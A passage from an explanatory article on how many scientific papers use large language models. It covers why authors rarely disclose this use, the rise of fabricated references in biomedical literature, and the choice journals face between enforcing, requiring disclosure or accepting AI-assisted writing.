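- **Tools.** Wolfrath and colleagues searched for names such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but not for Grammarly. At the BMJ Group, 12.7% of disclosures mentioned a writing assistant.
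- **Rejected manuscripts.** Manuscripts that were rejected or withdrawn before review were more likely to include a disclosure than those that journals accepted or returned for revision, according to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reproduced a news report on the JAMA and BMJ studies. Published papers would then have a lower rate than submissions.

An author can therefore answer the journal's question honestly and still have no disclosure in the published paper, so studies that search only published papers will overstate how many authors hide their LLM use.

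The ratio of LLM use to disclosure also depends heavily on the estimate of LLM use. He and Bu report 40 papers with signs of AI use for each disclosure in early 2025. They divide their estimate of the proportion of AI content, about 17%, by the disclosure rate of 0.43%. With the biomedical estimate of 77% for 2025 and the same disclosure rate, the ratio would be about 180 to 1.

### Why authors don't disclose

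Many authors may think they have nothing to disclose. According to Richard She, nearly all the journals in his study require disclosure only for AI use beyond minor copy editing. Saad and Ting found that almost all disclosures in astronomy mention grammar, clarity or language editing, which journals generally allow. They conclude that authors who stay silent are avoiding stigma rather than hiding misconduct. At the BMJ Group, 87% of authors who disclosed AI use said they used it to improve their writing.

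However, it is hard to draw a line between AI use that authors should disclose and use that they needn't. Nature's 2025 survey found widespread uncertainty about this, according to Academica's *Researchers split on AI use in academic writing*. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, the JAMA researchers' reply to a reader's letter, also suggests that authors disagree about it. One reader who commented on Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) has used voice-recognition software to dictate text for years because of a disability. The reader pointed out that this software and spellcheckers are both forms of AI, and would resent having the dictation software put in the same category as ChatGPT.

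He and Bu suggest that authors may also fear tougher scrutiny from editors and reviewers, doubts about their originality or damage to their reputation. About a third of respondents in Nature's 2025 survey considered AI-assisted writing unethical, so an author with three reviewers could reasonably expect one to disapprove. The link between disclosure and rejection at the JAMA journals fits this worry, but it doesn't show that editors penalised authors for disclosing, because weaker manuscripts may involve more AI use.

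Researchers' accounts of how often they disclose AI use don't match the disclosure rates. In the survey by Trivedi and colleagues, 70% of respondents in medicine said they always disclose it and 9% said they never do. If 52% of papers in 2024 were LLM-assisted and 70% of their authors disclosed it, about 36% of submissions to the BMJ Group should have included a disclosure. The actual figure was 5.7%. If 70% of authors who used AI disclosed it, that would mean only about 8% of submissions involved AI. Many respondents probably counted only uses they considered substantial, or gave the answer they thought they should.

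Few authors disclose using AI for drafting, and unclear rules about grammar checks can't explain why. At the JAMA journals, 8.2% of the authors who declared AI use said it was for generating or drafting content, which is about 0.2% of all submissions. In Nature's survey, 8% of researchers said they had used AI to write a first draft. Those researchers may have used it for only one of many papers, but that alone probably doesn't explain a fortyfold difference.

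Pangram classified six of the 5,077 papers in Richard She's analysis as fully AI-generated. None of the six disclosed AI use, although the journals required disclosure. He then checked 18 other papers published in 2025 by the same senior authors, and Pangram flagged passages in 16 of them as AI-written.

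## What the figure means for journals and readers

Dmitry Kobak thought the team had made a mistake when he first saw the results, and he accepted the numbers only after repeated checks, Wang (王) reported. Researchers outside the team found such high figures plausible, given how many people now use LLMs. Kyle Siler of the University of Toronto, whose own estimate for 2025 was 57%, said there was no going back. He wants future studies to look at how scientists use the tools, not only who uses them.

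Most of the worries about the 89% depend on whether an LLM wrote the text or only edited it. Kobak is concerned about LLM use in Results sections because LLMs tend to make things up and could invent data. But an LLM that only edits a Results section works from the authors' numbers, so the 58% estimated for Results in December 2025 doesn't mean that 58% of papers contain invented data. An LLM can still change a number or make a weak effect sound strong while editing a sentence, and someone who reads only the finished paper can't tell.

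Kobak also worries about introductions, where authors describe what researchers in their field believe. He said any bias in the models will spread through the whole literature. A slight bias would be hard to notice in one paper, but if it appeared in thousands of introductions, it could make a disputed view look like the consensus.

Lena Holzwarth warned that authors who leave all the writing to an LLM give up an essential part of research, which is putting ideas into words. According to the preprint, authors who only proofread an LLM's text may also overlook sloppy arguments. These concerns apply much more to people who have an LLM write the draft than to people who have it correct their own. In Nature's 2025 survey, far more researchers had used AI to edit a paper than to write a first draft, but they answered in spring 2024 and their habits may have changed.

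Andrew Gray pointed out that the similarity between polished and generated text also makes it hard for journals to screen out poor AI-generated papers.

### Invented references

Careless LLM use is easiest to measure in references, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked references in the archive used for the 89% estimate and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), about one paper in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited at least one paper that didn't exist. The rate was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023.

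Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that a team used software to check 97.1 million references in 2,471,758 papers from the PMC Open Access Subset against PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The software classified a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of these databases, and as an ordinary error if it matched a real paper but had the wrong identifier. The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and 91% of those papers had only one or two.

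These rates are tiny compared with 89%. Even if every paper with a fabricated reference was LLM-assisted, only about one LLM-assisted paper in 250 had one in early 2026. (This calculation and the others below are not in the studies.)

However, the audit probably missed most invented references, because it covered only the 77% of references that had a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if the reference listed a wrong one. The team also didn't measure how many fabricated references its software missed.

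Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found far more invented references. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from PMC and three preprint servers, then measured how far the share without a match had risen above its level before LLMs. Like the frequency gap for marker words, this measure depends on the baseline being right. They estimated that by August 2025, 0.27% of references in PMC were invented. That is about 8,140 in one month, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years.

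The PMC papers in the sample had an average of 51 references, so a rate of 0.27% is about one invented reference for every seven papers. If no paper had more than one, 14% of papers would be affected. An estimated 77% of papers in 2025 were LLM-assisted, so more than four in five of those would still have no invented references. The true share of affected papers is probably much lower than 14%, because the share of PMC papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by only 1.43 percentage points.

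Most LLM use therefore doesn't leave invented references in a paper. One likely reason is that models rarely add references unless someone asks for them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't request any. Invented references appeared only when prompts explicitly asked for sources. An author who asks only for better grammar is unlikely to get them.

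Fabricated references are increasing faster than LLM use. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose by about 65% between 2025 and early 2026. The share of papers using LLMs was already 77% in 2025, so it could have risen by at most 30%. Authors may be relying on LLMs for more of the work. Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest rise in fabricated references began in mid-2024, some 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and suggest that newer tools that search the web and compile citations contributed. Topaz's team couldn't determine the cause, and also lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers, as possibilities.

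Peer review catches few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into PMC and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. A journal's standing is only a rough guide to how common such references are. Rates were clearly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and clearly higher in the bottom tenth, with no consistent trend in between.

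Fabricated references can affect patients. In one paper that Topaz's team examined, 18 of 30 references were fake, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one member of the team works. Other articles, including systematic reviews that doctors use to make decisions about care, have already cited some of the fabricated references.

### More papers, and polish that means less

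LLMs may also help researchers write more papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors posted more preprints after they seemed to start using LLMs, though LLMs may not have caused all of the increase.

The same study found that polished prose no longer indicates good work. Among preprints without signs of LLM use, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published later in a peer-reviewed venue, but among LLM-assisted preprints, those with more complex writing were less likely to be. Sophisticated academic English used to be weak evidence that the authors had been careful, because it took skill and time to write, but an LLM can now produce it in seconds.

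Editors who have to sort through many submissions quickly can no longer use the quality of the writing as a clue to the quality of the research. The clue was useful, but it counted unfairly against good research by people who struggle with English, the authors LLMs help most.

The editor of an astrophysics journal, who blogs as telescoper, is worried about people who use LLMs to turn out plausible but flawed papers very quickly. He says such papers make up much of the increase in submissions at his journal. He isn't worried about competent scientists who use LLMs to work faster.

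Zhao and colleagues found that last authors on PMC papers with invented references had published 27% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers. By 2025 they had largely caught up. LLMs may have helped them, but people who publish a lot also have more chances to include an invented reference, which would produce the same pattern. On arXiv, the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that moderators rejected as in those they accepted.

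Most of the increase in invented references came from papers with a few bad references among many real ones, which suggests that many otherwise ordinary authors don't check what an LLM gives them. The share of PMC papers in which at least half the references had no match rose by only 0.018 percentage points.

Holzwarth and colleagues worry that faster writing will overload peer review and lower the quality of published research. They also cite evidence that reviewing has become faster as LLMs have spread. Faster reviewing could ease the load, but it could also mean that reviewers are reading less carefully.

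Most new biomedical papers probably involved an LLM, so readers can now learn little about whether to trust a paper from how fluent its prose is or whether it sounds like an LLM. They can learn more by looking up a few of the references behind the main claims.

### What journals now require

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI in January (ICMJE, 2026). *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* calls LLM use "ubiquitous" and makes people responsible for the accuracy of anything AI helps them produce.

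Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to state at submission whether they used AI to produce the work. Authors who did should explain how in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper. They can't list a chatbot as an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work.

Most leading journals have similar rules. Of the 5,114 highly ranked journals whose policies He and Bu classified in January 2025, 3,556 allowed AI but required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy, 27 banned authors from using AI and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, bringing the total to about 85%. *Science*, for example, lets authors use AI to help with writing if they declare it.

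The rules are less consistent about language editing. ICMJE's wording covers any AI use in producing a paper, which seems to include correcting grammar. But nearly all the journals in Richard She's detector study exempt minor copy editing. A researcher who uses ChatGPT to correct a paper's English may therefore have to disclose it to one journal but not another.

In a survey described in Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026), 74% of researchers were unclear about when they should disclose AI use. The publisher updated its guidelines in response. Routledge's editorial *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*, published in the journal on 2 December 2026, explains the latest policy changes by the journal's publisher.

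It is unclear whether journal policies on AI writing have much effect. He and Bu found that AI-generated text increased about equally fast in journals with and without a policy. But nearly all the policies permit AI writing and only call for authors to disclose it, so this is weak evidence of whether the policies work.

Authors don't appear to disclose their use of language models more often where journals require it. He and Bu found disclosures in 76 papers, two-thirds of them in journals with a policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one. This comparison is rough because 76 papers are very few and journals with a policy may publish more or fewer papers than the others. He and Bu also caution that some policies may have been too new to affect the papers they studied.

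### Enforce, disclose or accept?

People who favour enforcement can point to real harm and to how little publishers have done about it. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references. The team wants publishers to check the references in every manuscript, screen published papers, and correct or retract those whose conclusions are compromised. In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara write that authors must be accountable for the whole manuscript, including the references.

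Saad and Ting argue that journals can't succeed by policing LLM use itself, because the traces that reveal it are fading. They describe a journal that tries to catch users as "chasing a signal its targets are already erasing". Developers could add watermarks, deliberate statistical patterns in a model's text, but Saad and Ting say that any measure strong enough to work would have to cover the whole literature to police something most authors already do.

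This is a strong argument against using word lists for enforcement. It is a weaker argument against using detectors, because Pangram identified most of the sections that recent models had written from scratch in Richard She's test. Journals might therefore be able to catch text that an LLM wrote outright, even if they can't catch light editing.

The fading signal doesn't affect reference checks, since an invented paper is fake whether a person or an LLM made it up. But Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of invented references have entries in Google Scholar because published papers cite them, so a quick search may make them look real. A search also can't show whether a real paper supports the claim it's cited for.

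The case for disclosure is that readers need to know how authors used AI in order to judge the work. In *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, Leung (2026) says authors should report AI tools in the Methods section as rigorously as any other research instrument. Her article appeared on the blog of JMIR Publications, a publisher of medical journals.

Saad and Ting also favour disclosure, and they think authors would disclose more if language editing carried no stigma. They report that Claude Code helped with their programming and that Claude Opus 5 edited the prose and grammar of text they had drafted and revised themselves. Models like theirs rely on papers with disclosures, so more disclosures would also help researchers measure LLM use as marker words become less reliable.

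They say that removing the stigma "costs nothing", but that won't be easy while many researchers consider AI-assisted writing unethical. Disclosures may also be incomplete, since in telescoper's experience authors who declare LLM use tend to understate it.

If every author complied with disclosure rules, about nine papers in ten would carry a general statement about AI use, and readers would learn almost nothing from it. Disclosure would be more useful if authors specified whether they used AI to check grammar, draft the Discussion or run an analysis.

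Trattner (2026) argues in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* that current rules don't reveal which choices AI influenced, even though it now helps researchers decide what to study. He proposes that researchers keep a short record during the work so that others can check those choices. This would be much more informative than a sentence in the acknowledgements, but authors who don't disclose AI use now may not keep a record either.

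The third position is that language editing is too common and too harmless to need special treatment. Monnerat doesn't consider the 89% a scandal and thinks the debate about whether to use these tools is several years out of date. He worries more that researchers adopted them without training, which is how errors get into published papers. Saad and Ting write that stigma is now harder to justify than the editing. Any stigma also most affects researchers who write in a second language, because they probably use LLMs more.

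The main objection is that editing and writing are hard to separate. An LLM asked to improve a paragraph may change its argument, and an author who had an LLM write the whole Discussion could call that editing. Journals would struggle to prove otherwise because edited and generated text look so similar. Kobak's concern about bias in introductions could also apply to heavy editing.

Journals could combine these approaches. They could stop asking about LLM use for grammar, ask specific questions about its use in drafting, analysis and literature searches, and check the references in every manuscript. The case for checking references is the strongest, because reference errors are increasing and journals can look for them without knowing who used an LLM.
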